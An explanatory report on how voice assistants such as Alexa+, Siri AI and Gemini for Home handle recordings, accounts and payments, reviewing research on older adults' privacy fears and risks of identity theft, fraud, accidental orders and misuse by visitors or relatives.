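# Voice assistants and older users: privacy, identity theft and financial fraud

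## How a voice assistant handles speech, accounts and payments

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistant, whose successor on home speakers is Gemini for Home. They run on phones, televisions and smart speakers (home loudspeakers with microphones and sometimes a screen). Siri reached the public with the iPhone 4S in 2011. In a 2021 review of security research, *On the Security and Privacy Challenges of Virtual Assistants*, Bolton, Dargahi and colleagues put the number of smart speakers in the United States at 66 million by the end of 2018.

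Speaking can be much easier than typing for someone with poor eyesight or stiff hands, which is partly why families and care homes install voice assistants. But the same software keeps records of what people ask, and much of it can now make payments, so people worry that an assistant could help somebody steal an older person's identity or savings. The evidence includes actual losses, laboratory demonstrations that a loss is possible, and users' fears of one, and these are easy to confuse. Studies also use different minimum ages for "older", from 50 to 65, so one sample may include many people still in full-time work and another almost none.

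### One order, step by step

Suppose a 78-year-old woman asks the Amazon Echo in her kitchen to order dishwasher tablets. Her daughter gave her the speaker and set it up with the daughter's own Amazon account. Our knowledge of what happens next comes mostly from Amazon's description because, as Bolton and colleagues note, reliable detail about the inner design of commercial assistants is hard to find.

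Before the mother speaks, the Echo is already comparing the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, the word (such as "Alexa") that makes it start recording a request. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device does not store this sound or send it to the company until it finds a match. But it must briefly hold a little of the sound, because the audio it later sends includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

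When the speaker detects a match, its light turns blue and it streams a recording to Amazon's cloud, the computers in the company's data centres. Software there checks for the wake word again, using more computing power than the speaker has, and stops the stream if it doesn't find it. The name "Alex", or an "Alexa" on the television, can still cause an accidental activation, a recording that starts although nobody meant to address the assistant. When a customer joins Alexa+, the latest version of the assistant, Amazon also switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets the user make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. In either case, Amazon now holds a recording of the mother's voice, and perhaps of whoever was talking near her.

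Nearly all the remaining work happens on Amazon's computers (in 2025, the company ended an option that let a few Echo models process requests locally). Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and other software turns the transcript into an instruction, such as to order one pack of dishwasher tablets. Alexa+ uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this second step. The models pass the request to what Amazon calls "experts", bundles of software and instructions that each handle one type of task.

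Voice assistants can misinterpret speech. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alexa correctly interpreted 68.9% of 572,319 spoken words. The test predates current language models, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rates, but Amazon still warns customers in its *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) that Alexa may take a different action from the one they requested. Once a request has been interpreted, Amazon has it as both sound and text. Human reviewers also examine what Amazon describes as an extremely small sample of customers' interactions to train the software.

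The mother has not said who she is, where she lives or how she will pay. Amazon takes those details from the account linked to the device, which already stored a name, addresses, payment cards and a shopping history. According to Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?*, the order uses the default shipping address and payment settings, and past orders can help to pick the product. Unless the daughter has changed the default address, the tablets will arrive at her house.

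Amazon then charges the default card. Voice purchasing is on by default, but the account holder can switch it off or require a voice code, a short number spoken aloud to confirm a purchase. The card's issuer sees an ordinary Amazon charge and cannot tell from it who spoke. Nobody has to say the card number aloud, so a visitor cannot overhear it, but a visitor also does not need it to buy something.

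After a voice order, the account's Alexa history contains the recording, the transcript and the assistant's reply. The order appears separately in the account's order history, so deleting the recording does not delete the order.

### The person speaking and the account holder

The account holder is the person whose login, payment card and history the device uses, here the daughter. She accepted Amazon's terms on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under her account, so her mother may never have seen them. Alexa can respond without identifying which of them is speaking. In 2021 Bolton and colleagues found that voice assistants had little voice authentication and would respond to anyone who said the wake word. Amazon's optional speaker recognition software, Voice ID, judges who is talking by comparing the voice with a stored sample. Amazon presents it mainly as a way to personalise the service.

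The split exposes both women, because the mother or a visitor of hers can spend the daughter's money, and the daughter can open the Alexa history on her phone and play back what her mother said in her kitchen. Alexa+ will also store notes on request, and Amazon cautions that anyone using the customer's devices may be able to access them. On Google's speakers, once one person switches a home to the new assistant, everyone there can use it immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, and the home cannot go back to the old one.

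Some retirement communities use a version of Alexa that lets property managers install and run devices across a building. The property manager registers the devices to its own account and, under Amazon's *Alexa Smart Properties Terms of Use*, must obtain residents' consent where the law requires it. Amazon deletes voice recordings from these devices after processing them, which is stricter than its usual practice in private homes, but it keeps other information about the interactions. Residents cannot connect an Alexa profile from home to the Echo in their room, according to Amazon's *Alexa Smart Properties for Senior Living End User FAQs*.

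### When an outside company joins the conversation

If the mother had asked for a pizza instead, her request might have gone to a third-party voice app, an outside developer's service that people use through the assistant. Amazon calls these apps skills, or "add-ons" inside Alexa+. A listener may not notice the handover. If a customer does not name a skill, Amazon may send the content of the request to several skills and launch the one its software rates best able to respond.

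Skill developers receive the content of requests, sometimes as a text transcript, but never the voice recording. By default Amazon does not share the customer's personal information with them, but a customer can allow it to share details such as a name and email address for a restaurant booking. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass on relevant information from a customer's other interactions so that the developer can personalise the service. Even ordinary questions can be shared outside the company. Amazon's *Third-Party Information Providers for Alexa* lists Microsoft's search engine Bing as a service with which Amazon may exchange the content of requests and other account information.

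How much an outside seller learns from a purchase depends on which company stores the card. If the skill uses the card on file at Amazon, Amazon sends the card number and expiry date to a payment processor with the account holder's permission. The developer may get the customer's name, email address, phone numbers, shipping and billing addresses and the last four digits of the card. A skill can also charge a card that the customer has stored with the outside company, as Amazon explains in its design guidance for developers. The account holder's voice-purchasing settings may not cover such a payment, so a daughter who has turned off voice purchasing at Amazon could still find a charge from a pizza company.

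If she does, the outside company sends its confirmation to the email address on the Amazon account, and a customer with a complaint must contact that company directly, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. The mother, who placed the order, may not see the confirmation. Deleting the request from the Alexa history does not delete the developer's own records.

### Identity theft, deception and exploitation

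Identity theft is the use of another person's identifying details without permission, usually to get money, credit or access to accounts. For example, a thief might learn a retired man's date of birth and address and take out a credit card in his name. In fraud by deception, the victim makes a payment or gives up information because someone has lied to them. A caller might claim to work for a bank's security department and persuade a widow to move her savings to a "safe" account. Financial exploitation is the improper use of an older person's money or property, by a stranger or by someone they trust, such as a grandson who orders headphones for himself on his grandmother's account.

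A single case can involve more than one of these problems, but it helps to distinguish them because they depend on different parts of the system. An identity thief wants the details held in the account and the stored records. The grandson doesn't need those details, only a speaker within earshot and a setting that allows the purchase. A voice code might stop him if he doesn't know it, but it would not protect a person who believes a fraudster's story and says the code herself.

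### What assistants can buy and book in late 2026

For most of their history, smart speakers could do little with money beyond reordering household goods. Amazon has gone furthest past this with Alexa+, which can order takeaway food, reserve a restaurant table, book a ride and schedule a home repair. For some bookings, such as haircuts and massages, the customer must first create or link an account with an outside company, according to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*. In October, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Amazon had also partnered with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO. Alexa+ is now open to all customers in the United States. Since February 2026, members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery and media subscription, have had it at no extra charge, and others pay $19.99 a month for the full version (Amazon, 2026).

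In May 2026 Amazon also merged its shopping chatbot with the assistant to create Alexa for Shopping. Owners of an Echo Show, the smart speaker with a screen, can now browse and buy from the whole Amazon store by voice. Amazon's announcement describes several degrees of automation, and the differences matter for anyone worried about unwanted spending. A "scheduled action" can put pet food in the cart every month, but the customer still has to check out. "Auto Buy" purchases an item when it reaches a price the customer has set. "Buy for Me" completes an entire purchase from another retailer, using the customer's primary address and credit card. What someone tells the Echo also shapes what the shopping app suggests, and vice versa. In *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, Sood (2026) counted over 100 tasks that the assistant could handle in the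 shopping app and on the website by late October, including managing subscriptions and tracking refunds.

The latest addition is Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay other companies during a conversation, using the payment method saved in their Amazon account. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) presents this as available now, but in July the tools for outside companies were still in preview, and Fandango, Priceline, Taskrabbit and two others only planned to use the wallet by the end of the year. Amazon has a clear commercial motive. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in April that customers on Alexa+ were completing three times more purchases on their devices, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Turns Alexa Into Its Next Storefront* (2026). That figure does not separate older customers from the rest, and people who took up Alexa+ early may have been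 keener shoppers already.

Google has put its buying tools mainly on phones and computers. Its Universal Cart, announced at its 2026 developer conference for a summer release in the United States, collects products from different shops in Google Search and the Gemini app. Customers then pay with Google Pay in a few taps or complete the purchase on the shop's own site. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) also describes a payment system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person. The customer sets the brands, products and spending limit in advance. A related feature watches for a price drop and can then buy the item, but Google always asks the customer to review the price, address and payment method first.

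It is less clear whether a Google speaker will take a spoken order. Google's current feature list for Gemini for Home covers music, timers, calendars, shopping lists and the control of lights and appliances, but not purchases. However, an older help page, *Make purchases in actions with your speaker or Smart Display*, explains how to buy things through the previous assistant, and Google told customers in late 2025 that the new one supports all the same actions. Going by the feature list alone, an unintended spoken order is less of a risk for an older person with a Google speaker than for one with an Echo.

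Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, with the iPhone software iOS 27 in September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). In July, Lovejoy (2026) found in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that a test version could draw on information held in other companies' apps, which may let a spoken question retrieve more of a person's private details. Siri AI can already carry out some tasks, but wider control over Apple's own apps is not due before spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

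## What older adults worry about and what they understand

Much of the research on older people's fears about voice assistants dates from about 2020 and 2021, so the participants were judging a simpler product than today's. The samples are also small. The five interview studies specifically about voice assistants included 56 people in all, which is enough to learn what kinds of worry exist but not how common each one is.

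### Fears about money, hackers and listening

Kim (2021), in *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant*, invited 18 residents of an assisted-living facility in the New York area to talk to an Amazon Echo in groups of three. They were aged 74 to 91, and none had used a smart speaker before. They made 234 requests, most often about health (91) or for music (66), and found speaking quick and convenient. But an 84-year-old woman asked what would happen if somebody else asked the Echo for her checking account balance, and whether she could set up a password or security question so that only she would get an answer.

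Kim attributes worries like hers partly to a misunderstanding. Most residents did not realise that the assistant looks things up on the internet. They thought it drew on information stored in the device, which they would have to enter themselves, and they feared that other people could then get their details by asking for them. An Echo could read out a bank balance only if somebody had connected it to the bank. But the woman was right that a speaker may answer anyone who addresses it, and the password she proposed is much like the voice code that Amazon offers for purchases. Several residents also expected to pay a monthly fee, which was wrong at the time, but some Alexa+ customers now pay one.

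People who already used the devices had similar fears. Bonilla and Martin-Hammond (2020), in *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Intelligent Voice Assistant Privacy*, ran a pilot study with seven people aged 60 or over, five with Alexa devices and two with Google Home. Most had received the device as a gift from relatives. All seven had privacy concerns, and three were afraid of hackers. One woman did not describe a loss of her own but had heard of people breaking into assistants to get "personal information and codes". She assumed a device on her home Wi-Fi could reach the passcodes she used there.

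Other worries in the pilot came from experience. One woman was sitting with several friends when Alexa asked them to repeat their question, though nobody had spoken to it. She found this "freaky". An accidental activation like this could understandably make someone wonder what else the device had picked up. The concern can also extend to other people's private information. In *Multifaceted perspectives about digital home assistants and privacy from older adults* (Lachs, Mitzner and colleagues, 2025), one interview participant worried about discussing friends' serious illnesses with her husband while the Echo was in the room.

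Older people most often tell researchers that they want to protect their financial information. For *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults’ Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) interviewed 43 Americans aged 65 to 89 about technology in general. About half named financial details such as bank account and card numbers, and about half saw cybercriminals as the main threat. One participant, who joked about having debts and no money to steal, still feared "my identity being taken" and losing financial security as a result. Only seven of the 43 used a smart speaker or voice assistant, so the interviews are better evidence about fear of online crime than about fear of voice assistants.

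Still, research on the devices themselves shows the same priority. Murad, Munteanu and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy of Voice-Enabled Smart Home Technologies for Older Adults*, showed Echo speakers and voice-controlled locks, cameras and thermostats to 12 people aged 70 to 90. Participants generally felt that their data was "not important to anyone", except for financial information. Similarly, one person whom Lachs and colleagues interviewed was "not too worried about privacy" but did worry about hackers getting into accounts and stealing. A researcher who asks such a person only about privacy may conclude that they have few concerns and miss their fear of theft.

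Older adults who worry about theft nearly always have a stranger in mind. None of the 43 people Zou and colleagues interviewed named a relative or carer as a threat, although the researchers note that relatives are a major source of fraud against older people. Half had shared passwords, mostly with family, mainly so that someone could get into their accounts after a death or in an emergency. This is sensible planning, but sharing an Amazon password also gives the relative access to Alexa recordings and a payment card.

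### A survey in which older people were less concerned

Despite the widespread fear of theft, Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy concerns of older adults using voice assistant systems*, found that older people trusted voice assistants more than younger people did. Between February 2020 and April 2021, they surveyed 60 adults aged 18 to 64 (average age 36) and 55 adults aged 65 or over (average age 73). They adapted a standard internet privacy questionnaire to voice assistants, with six questions answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and two answered yes or no.

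| Question about the voice assistant | Aged 18–64 | Aged 65 or over | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that it collects data with your consent | 6.1 | 7.6 | 0.005 |
| Confident that the data are securely stored | 5.3 | 7.1 | 0.001 |
| Confident that the data are properly used with your consent | 5.1 | 7.5 | below 0.001 |
| Think that it securely protects your data | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.001 |
| Think that the data need to be highly protected | 8.6 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
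| Comfortable with companies monitoring daily activities to personalise services | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| Think new privacy regulation is critical | 93.3% | 70.9% | 0.002 |
| Want it to be more active, for example by starting conversations | 28.3% | 20.0% | 0.30 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Spangler and colleagues treated anything below 0.05 as statistically significant. The older group was significantly more confident on all four questions about how the assistant handles data. The groups barely differed on the other two scale questions. Older people were about as uneasy as younger people about companies monitoring their daily activities, and they wanted strong protection for the data about as much. A footnote to the results describes higher scores as showing less concern, which fits the questions about confidence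 but not the one about strong protection. The survey therefore shows that older people trusted the companies more, but it doesn't show that they cared less about what the companies do.

The letter by Spangler and colleagues is inconsistent about whether older and younger people differ in their support for regulation. In the results section, they write that the difference was not significant, but their table lists a p-value of 0.002. The table appears to be right, because 56 of 60 younger people and 39 of 55 older people wanted new rules, and a standard test on those counts gives roughly the same p-value. In the discussion, they also describe older adults as having less desire for strict regulation, though seven in ten older participants still wanted new rules.

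In an earlier summary of the same 55 participants, *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021) reported that 71% believed the data was used with consent and 71% wanted new regulation. At least two in five participants must therefore have held both views. A person can trust a company to behave well and still want a law to make sure that it continues to.

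A bigger difficulty is that more than half of the older group had cognitive impairment. The survey was part of a project to detect cognitive decline from the way people give voice commands, and the researchers recruited many participants through geriatric clinics. Of the 55 older adults, 28 had mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent, and one had dementia. The researchers classed everyone in the younger group as healthy. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of age with those of impairment, and the letter gives no separate averages for the 26 older people without impairment. The groups also differed by sex (77% of the younger adults were women, against 42% of the older ones). The researchers did not know how much technology anyone had used before, so some of the confident answers may have come from people with little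 experience of voice assistants.

Eleven participants also completed short interviews. Spangler and colleagues sorted their concerns into three themes chosen in advance. Five people talked about unwanted sharing of information, four about the device listening in and two about tracking. Theft was not one of the themes, so the counts cannot show whether anyone worried about it.

The survey did not measure theft either, as it had no question about stolen money, misused cards or hijacked accounts. Spangler and colleagues nonetheless warn in their discussion that older adults' pattern of concern raises their potential risk of "identity and financial theft". They cite one paper for this, *Online Privacy Perceptions of Older Adults* by Zeissig and colleagues (2017).

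That paper deals with online privacy in general. *The Effects of Digital Literacy, Privacy Self-efficacy, and Privacy Concerns* (Anaraky, Risius and Knijnenburg, 2022) cites it as finding that older adults were less likely to protect themselves against privacy risks, but more confident than younger adults that they could. Zeissig's team had expected older adults to be less confident. They concluded that they had measured how capable people felt, which may differ from how well people protect themselves.

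These findings give some support to the idea that some older adults are overconfident and take too few precautions, which would fit the high confidence scores in the later survey. But to link overconfidence to theft, researchers would have to show that overconfident people lose money or have their identities stolen more often, and that voice assistants contributed. Spangler and colleagues tested neither, so their warning remains a hypothesis.

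### What five users believed about Amazon

Spangler and colleagues also say that it is unclear whether their older participants understood the risks. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, examined this question with five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York. The researchers recruited them through senior centres, looking for people whom technology studies often miss. Each participant received an Echo Show and used it for at least five weeks, on an account the researchers had created so they could see the usage logs. The interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, long before Alexa+.

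The method comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. For instance, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Judging whether information has moved appropriately requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it was passed on.

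Cuadra and colleagues wrote these elements on cards in plain language. One combination described the participant using Alexa to send her doctor the answers to a health questionnaire. The participant placed it under "appropriate" or "inappropriate", or somewhere in between. The interviewer could then add a condition, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential or selling it to others, and ask again. The researchers used the logs to personalize the cards, so a woman who had used a stretching app got a card naming its maker, Matchbox.io.

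Before the sorting began, the interviewer asked what each recipient did. None of the five participants took "an Amazon employee" to mean someone who develops or monitors Alexa. Most thought of Amazon as a shop that delivers parcels and pictured its staff in warehouses or delivery vans. The participant with the most technical experience, an 85-year-old woman who managed her own website, was sure Amazon's employees would know what she bought but said "they can't hear me in my house". She evidently did not know about Amazon's human reviewers.

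The participants also did not realise that separate companies had built some of the services they used through Alexa. One woman blamed Alexa for not playing the song she wanted, but it was her free Spotify subscription that did not allow requests for particular songs. Others were annoyed with Alexa for playing Spotify's advertisements. The same confusion would be more serious if an outside company charged someone for an order they didn't recognise.

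Nobody was certain who could access the recordings. One woman guessed that anyone involved in creating Alexa might be able to, and perhaps the researcher too. A 62-year-old woman had grown very attached to her Echo. She said good morning and good night to it, decorated it with white stones and trusted it more than she trusted many people, partly because she felt it would not judge her as her family might. She did not want her questions to make her look "crazy". But Cuadra and colleagues point out that someone in her position might give relatives her Amazon password, thinking of it as a shopping password, and that they could then listen to those questions.

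The cards also changed what people said they cared about. The 85-year-old with the website first said, "I'm at a stage where I don't care." But when she considered particular flows, she accepted almost none except sending the health questionnaire to her doctor. She did not want her doctor to learn about her other interests, for example if she was on a dating site, or even see when she had answered the questionnaire. She seems to have expected that Alexa, like a paper form, would not normally record the minute she finished. The 62-year-old had said she had nothing to hide, but she also rejected many flows.

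More detail did not always lead to more objections. The one man in the group, who was 67, first opposed sending Amazon the times he used the device. When the interviewer asked him to suppose that it helped Amazon make a better product, he agreed to it as long as he could say yes or no. Four of the five were content for Amazon staff to receive the questions they had asked Alexa, but only one would have let her doctor see them, and she was hesitant.

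Participants may have felt some pressure to put something in the space on the screen labelled "inappropriate", and the interviewer suggested reasons they might not have thought of alone. With five people and no younger group, the study cannot show how common these beliefs are or whether they are peculiar to older users. The cards covered only the times of use, the questions asked, a list of interests inferred from use, and the health answers. Because none concerned payment details, the sorting provides little direct evidence about theft, but the interviews revealed misunderstandings about accounts and passwords that could expose someone to it.

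The exercise took between 52 minutes and two hours and ten minutes, and one participant needed a second call to finish. Another said, "This is worse than going to school," but chose to carry on. Cuadra and colleagues found that participants were more tired after this interview than after any of their others about the device, even though they had considered only a small fraction of the possible flows. The researchers conclude that it is unrealistic to expect users to specify every preference, and that the default settings should match what people already expect.

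### An informed trade-off or missing knowledge?

There are two common explanations for why many older people report little concern. They may understand roughly what the companies do and accept it in exchange for a useful service, or they may not know enough to be worried. People who have accepted a trade-off should be able to say what they are giving up, and learning more should not change their behaviour much, whereas new facts should change what people say or do if they lacked knowledge.

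The interviews by Lachs and colleagues contain the clearest example of someone deliberately giving up privacy for convenience. The researchers gave an Echo Show to people aged 61 to 91 who had had difficulty walking or climbing stairs for at least ten years, and interviewed 14 of them after ten weeks. Ten had no specific privacy concern. One explained: "I've had to give up privacy from the beginning of having a disability." This person wanted an easier life and would choose the technology over privacy. It would be patronising to treat that as ignorance. Ten of the 14 also said they had read the terms of use, which most younger customers probably could not say.

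Even in this group, most did not know that they could mute the microphone. When the interviewer told them, eight said they would. Eight had never explored the privacy settings. All 14 nevertheless felt in control of the information they shared. As one put it, "I decide what I will use it for." That reasonably describes deliberate requests, but not recordings that start by accident. People who give up privacy for convenience are not making a fully informed choice if they don't know they can mute the microphone before a private conversation.

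The trade-off explanation also assumes that people chose to have the device. Murad and colleagues found that people often had not actively decided to get one, because somebody else had arranged it, and most of the people in the pilot by Bonilla and Martin-Hammond had been given theirs. Murad and colleagues' participants spoke of trading privacy for benefits, but they described the exchange as inevitable. Most of the five people who used the cards were similarly resigned. They felt that their privacy was already under attack from many directions and saw no reasonable way to protect it. A questionnaire may not distinguish people who have given up from people who have weighed the options and are satisfied.

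Larger studies support the idea that knowledge makes a difference, although they are not about voice assistants. *Privacy apathy in later life?* (Gallistl, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues, 2025) analysed a late-2023 online survey of 3,030 internet users aged 60 or over in Austria, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain. About half reported no awareness that companies monitor people's behaviour online, and awareness was lower among the older participants. Those who were aware were more likely to take protective measures, even if they viewed the monitoring positively. This pattern would be hard to explain if most people who do nothing had knowingly accepted the monitoring. But the survey cannot show that awareness causes people to protect themselves, because people who are good with computers may be more likely both to know about monitoring and to change their settings.

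*Bridging the Age Gap* reports an experiment with 625 older and younger adults that comes closer to observing real decisions. Participants used a recipe website that offered a personalised service if they accepted cookies (small files that let a site recognise a visitor), and the researchers recorded who accepted. Some of the difference between older and younger people could be traced to privacy literacy, or how much they knew about privacy, but there may be other causes. Deciding whether to accept cookies on a recipe site also has much lower stakes than deciding whether to have a microphone in the kitchen.

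Some evidence also suggests that older people weigh these decisions carefully. Anaraky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which older adults were more likely than younger ones to base their privacy decisions on comparing costs and benefits. But careful people can still reason from wrong facts. The woman who thought that Amazon knew only about her shopping was reasoning sensibly from what she believed. She and several others were uninformed or mistaken about particular facts, such as who could hear a recording, rather than uninterested in privacy.

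Lack of knowledge seems to explain more of the low concern than informed acceptance does, at least where recordings and outside companies are involved. Some users do face a real trade-off between privacy and usefulness, especially disabled people who get a lot of practical help from the device. The amount of concern researchers find also depends partly on whom they ask. All seven people in Bonilla and Martin-Hammond's pilot had privacy concerns, and one had stopped using her device because of them. Lachs and colleagues interviewed people who had chosen to keep using their devices, so those who disliked them most had probably already given them up.

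Teaching older users about privacy does not seem easy, though. None of the seven pilot participants knew that Amazon and Google publish privacy guides. After looking at them, all seven thought the guides could answer some of their questions, but they said they usually skim such pages or agree and move on. One did not understand the term "crash reports" and wondered whether the assistant could crash like a computer. The participants asked for pictures, step-by-step instructions and perhaps a class when somebody buys a device.

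### Why age is a poor measure of vulnerability

Zou and colleagues argue that age alone is a poor guide to who comes to harm. In their interviews, the people who had suffered more concrete privacy harms tended to have lower incomes, use less technology and know less about it. Participants generally thought that younger people faced the same risks, but felt more exposed to cybercrime themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether older people are defrauded more often than younger people, and it varies with the type of fraud.

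Many of the 43 also protected themselves by adjusting their settings and choosing carefully what to disclose, and about half avoided tasks such as banking on public computers or Wi-Fi. One woman had once forgotten to log out of Facebook at a library, and a stranger posted nonsense from her account, so she now always signs out. Two participants helped to run computer classes at their senior centres. Gallistl and colleagues likewise conclude that many older internet users, though by no means all, protect their privacy competently.

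The studies do not show that older people understand voice assistants less well than everyone else. Kim suggests that the residents' misunderstandings may be common to all first-time users, and that study had no younger group for comparison. A younger person might be just as unsure whether Amazon's staff can listen to recordings.

Assuming that an older person cannot cope has its own drawbacks. Zou and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning relatives took over so completely that the older person lost independence and had less chance to learn about threats. The assumption may also put people off voice assistants. Several of the residents Kim interviewed rejected the Echo because they saw it as an aid for people who could no longer manage. A 79-year-old woman thought it might suit somebody with Alzheimer's disease but said she was "not like that". She might also refuse a spending limit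 or a voice code if a company presented it as a feature for the frail.

Some older people are at much greater risk than others, and they may be the hardest to study. Zou and colleagues excluded people with serious cognitive impairment, and their participants had more education than the general population. Thirteen of the 14 people Lachs and colleagues interviewed had a university degree. Spangler and colleagues included people with impairment but combined their scores with everyone else's. A volunteer who taught computer classes told Zou and colleagues about another missing group, people with only a home phone and no email, who never came to the classes.

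## Spoken commands from someone other than the account holder

An 84-year-old woman in Kim's study asked what would happen if somebody else requested her bank balance. She had noticed a basic weakness in voice assistants. Unlike a bank clerk, who can ask a stranger for identification, a smart speaker that answers any voice lets anyone in the room use the account holder's permissions without a password, and often without touching anything.

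Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that "anyone speaking to Alexa can operate" lights, plugs and other connected products. How much a visitor can do therefore depends largely on what the account holder has connected and which protections are on.

### What a visitor could reach by speaking

Takeaway food, rides and tickets would be more useful to a dishonest visitor than shopping orders. A thief visiting the mother whose daughter set up her Echo, for example, would gain little from ordering dishwasher tablets that are delivered to the daughter's house. Sood reports that customers can now change delivery instructions in conversation with Alexa, but Amazon announced this for its shopping app and desktop website, where a visitor would normally need the account holder's phone or login.

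A voice assistant can also send messages without the account holder's agreement. Bolton and colleagues recount a 2018 newspaper report about a woman in Portland, Oregon, whose Alexa device recorded her talking to her husband about hardwood floors and, without her knowledge, sent the audio to someone in her address book. The couple lost some privacy but no money, though a device could send out a conversation about a pension or a diagnosis in the same way.

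Bolton and colleagues also warn that one person could quite easily question another's assistant to extract stored personal information. A calendar can hold such information even if its owner enters little of it. When Alexa+ reserves a restaurant table, it automatically adds the meal to the customer's calendar, according to Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*. A few appointments and contacts could make a fraudulent phone call more convincing, though they would not normally be enough to open a credit card in someone's name.

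### Which banking voice apps still work

In 2018, the Press Herald reported that large American banks were starting to offer balances and bill payments through voice assistants, and that customers might soon be able to send money to friends by voice. Published lists of these services are now unreliable. *Non-Invasive Challenge Response Authentication for Voice Transactions with Smart Home Behavior* (Hayashi and Ruggiero, 2020) described Alexa skills from Capital One, American Express and Axis Bank, but American Express closed its equivalent for Google's assistant in 2021, according to its page *Amex Action on Google*. Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* states that the company ended all "Conversational Actions", its name for a type of third-party voice app, in 2023, so any bank that had built its service this way lost it.

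Amazon has kept its older skills available under Alexa+, so banking through an Echo may still be possible. Two American credit unions (banks owned by their members) advertised Alexa skills, Connexus in April 2024 and ABNB in February 2025.

| Service | What customers could do by voice | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| American Express on Google's assistant | Hear balances and recent transactions, pay the card bill | Closed in September 2021 |
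| Other banks' Conversational Actions on Google's assistant | Varied by bank | Closed in June 2023 |
| Capital One on Alexa | Check balances, track spending, pay bills | Available in 2020, unclear now |
| American Express on Alexa | Hear account information, make payments | Available in 2020, unclear now |
| Axis Bank on Alexa | Hear balances and past transactions, block cards | Available in 2020, unclear now |
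| Connexus on Alexa | Transfer money, pay loans and bills | Available in April 2024, unclear now |
| ABNB on Alexa | Review spending, transfer money between connected accounts | Available in February 2025, unclear now |
| U.S. Bank on Alexa and Siri | Get information, pay a U.S. Bank credit card | Unclear now |

A family can check in the Alexa app whether an older relative's Echo is linked to a bank. The app's store section lists the skills enabled on the account, according to Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+*.

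Some of these services limited theft by restricting where the money could go. American Banker's *U.S. Bank using Alexa, Siri — but not for payments* reported that U.S. Bank customers could pay only their own credit card bill with the bank, from their own checking account there. A visitor who paid the bill by voice would cause confusion but could not take the money. By August 2026, U.S. Bank was promoting an assistant inside its banking app, which customers reach only after entering the bank's secure service.

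Hearing a balance was often easier than moving money. American Express required a four-digit PIN for every bill payment on Google's assistant but let customers choose whether to require one for account information. If the woman in Kim's study had linked such an account without the optional PIN, a visitor could probably have heard her balance. Connexus warned customers that the device would read their financial information aloud and had them create a PIN.

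Linking a skill to a customer's account determines which account the assistant opens, but it doesn't identify the person asking. A PIN or speaker recognition would have to do that. ABNB was therefore wrong to tell customers that nobody else could get into their finances because the skill was linked to their own account.

### Accidental orders

In the best-known case of accidental ordering, a television news presenter in January 2017 repeated a remark about a little girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and Echo speakers in viewers' homes responded. Fortune (2017) wrote that the speakers "started making orders themselves", but eWeek wrote that they were "attempting to order dollhouses". The incident is good evidence that a broadcast can trigger a purchase request, but weaker evidence that viewers lost money, because an attempted order costs nothing.

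A technical fault could also cause an unwanted charge. In its instructions for companies that sell through Alexa+, Amazon warns that a customer could pay twice if Alexa+ repeats the final payment request and the seller processes it again. It requires sellers to keep the result of each request for at least 24 hours so that they can recognise a repeat. If a seller gets this wrong, an older person who finds two identical charges may think she ordered twice and forgot.

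### Orders the user does not remember

An older user may order vitamins on Monday and not recognise them on Thursday. In that case nobody has misused the account, and she may need help returning the parcel rather than a fraud investigation. Relatives who assume theft could wrongly accuse a carer. The recording in the Alexa history may show who spoke, provided that nobody has deleted it.

Memory loss makes purchases harder to recognise, but some are hard for anyone to recognise. An Auto Buy order, for example, may go through weeks after the customer chose the target price. Scheduled actions are easier to notice because the customer still has to check out, but they can follow fairly complicated instructions. Digital Commerce 360 gives the example of adding sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the customer has not bought any in the last two months.

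The card statement may not help either, because it will probably show a company that the mother never knew she was dealing with. Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* tells outside companies that Amazon does not initiate the charge and is not the merchant of record (the business formally responsible for the sale).

### Visitors, relatives and paid carers

A visitor needs no technical skill to place an order on someone else's account. Hayashi and Ruggiero cite a child's $300 order on a parent's account as an example of weak payment checks. The child may not have understood the cost, but an adult guest could do the same thing knowingly. The account holder might then find out only from the confirmation email.

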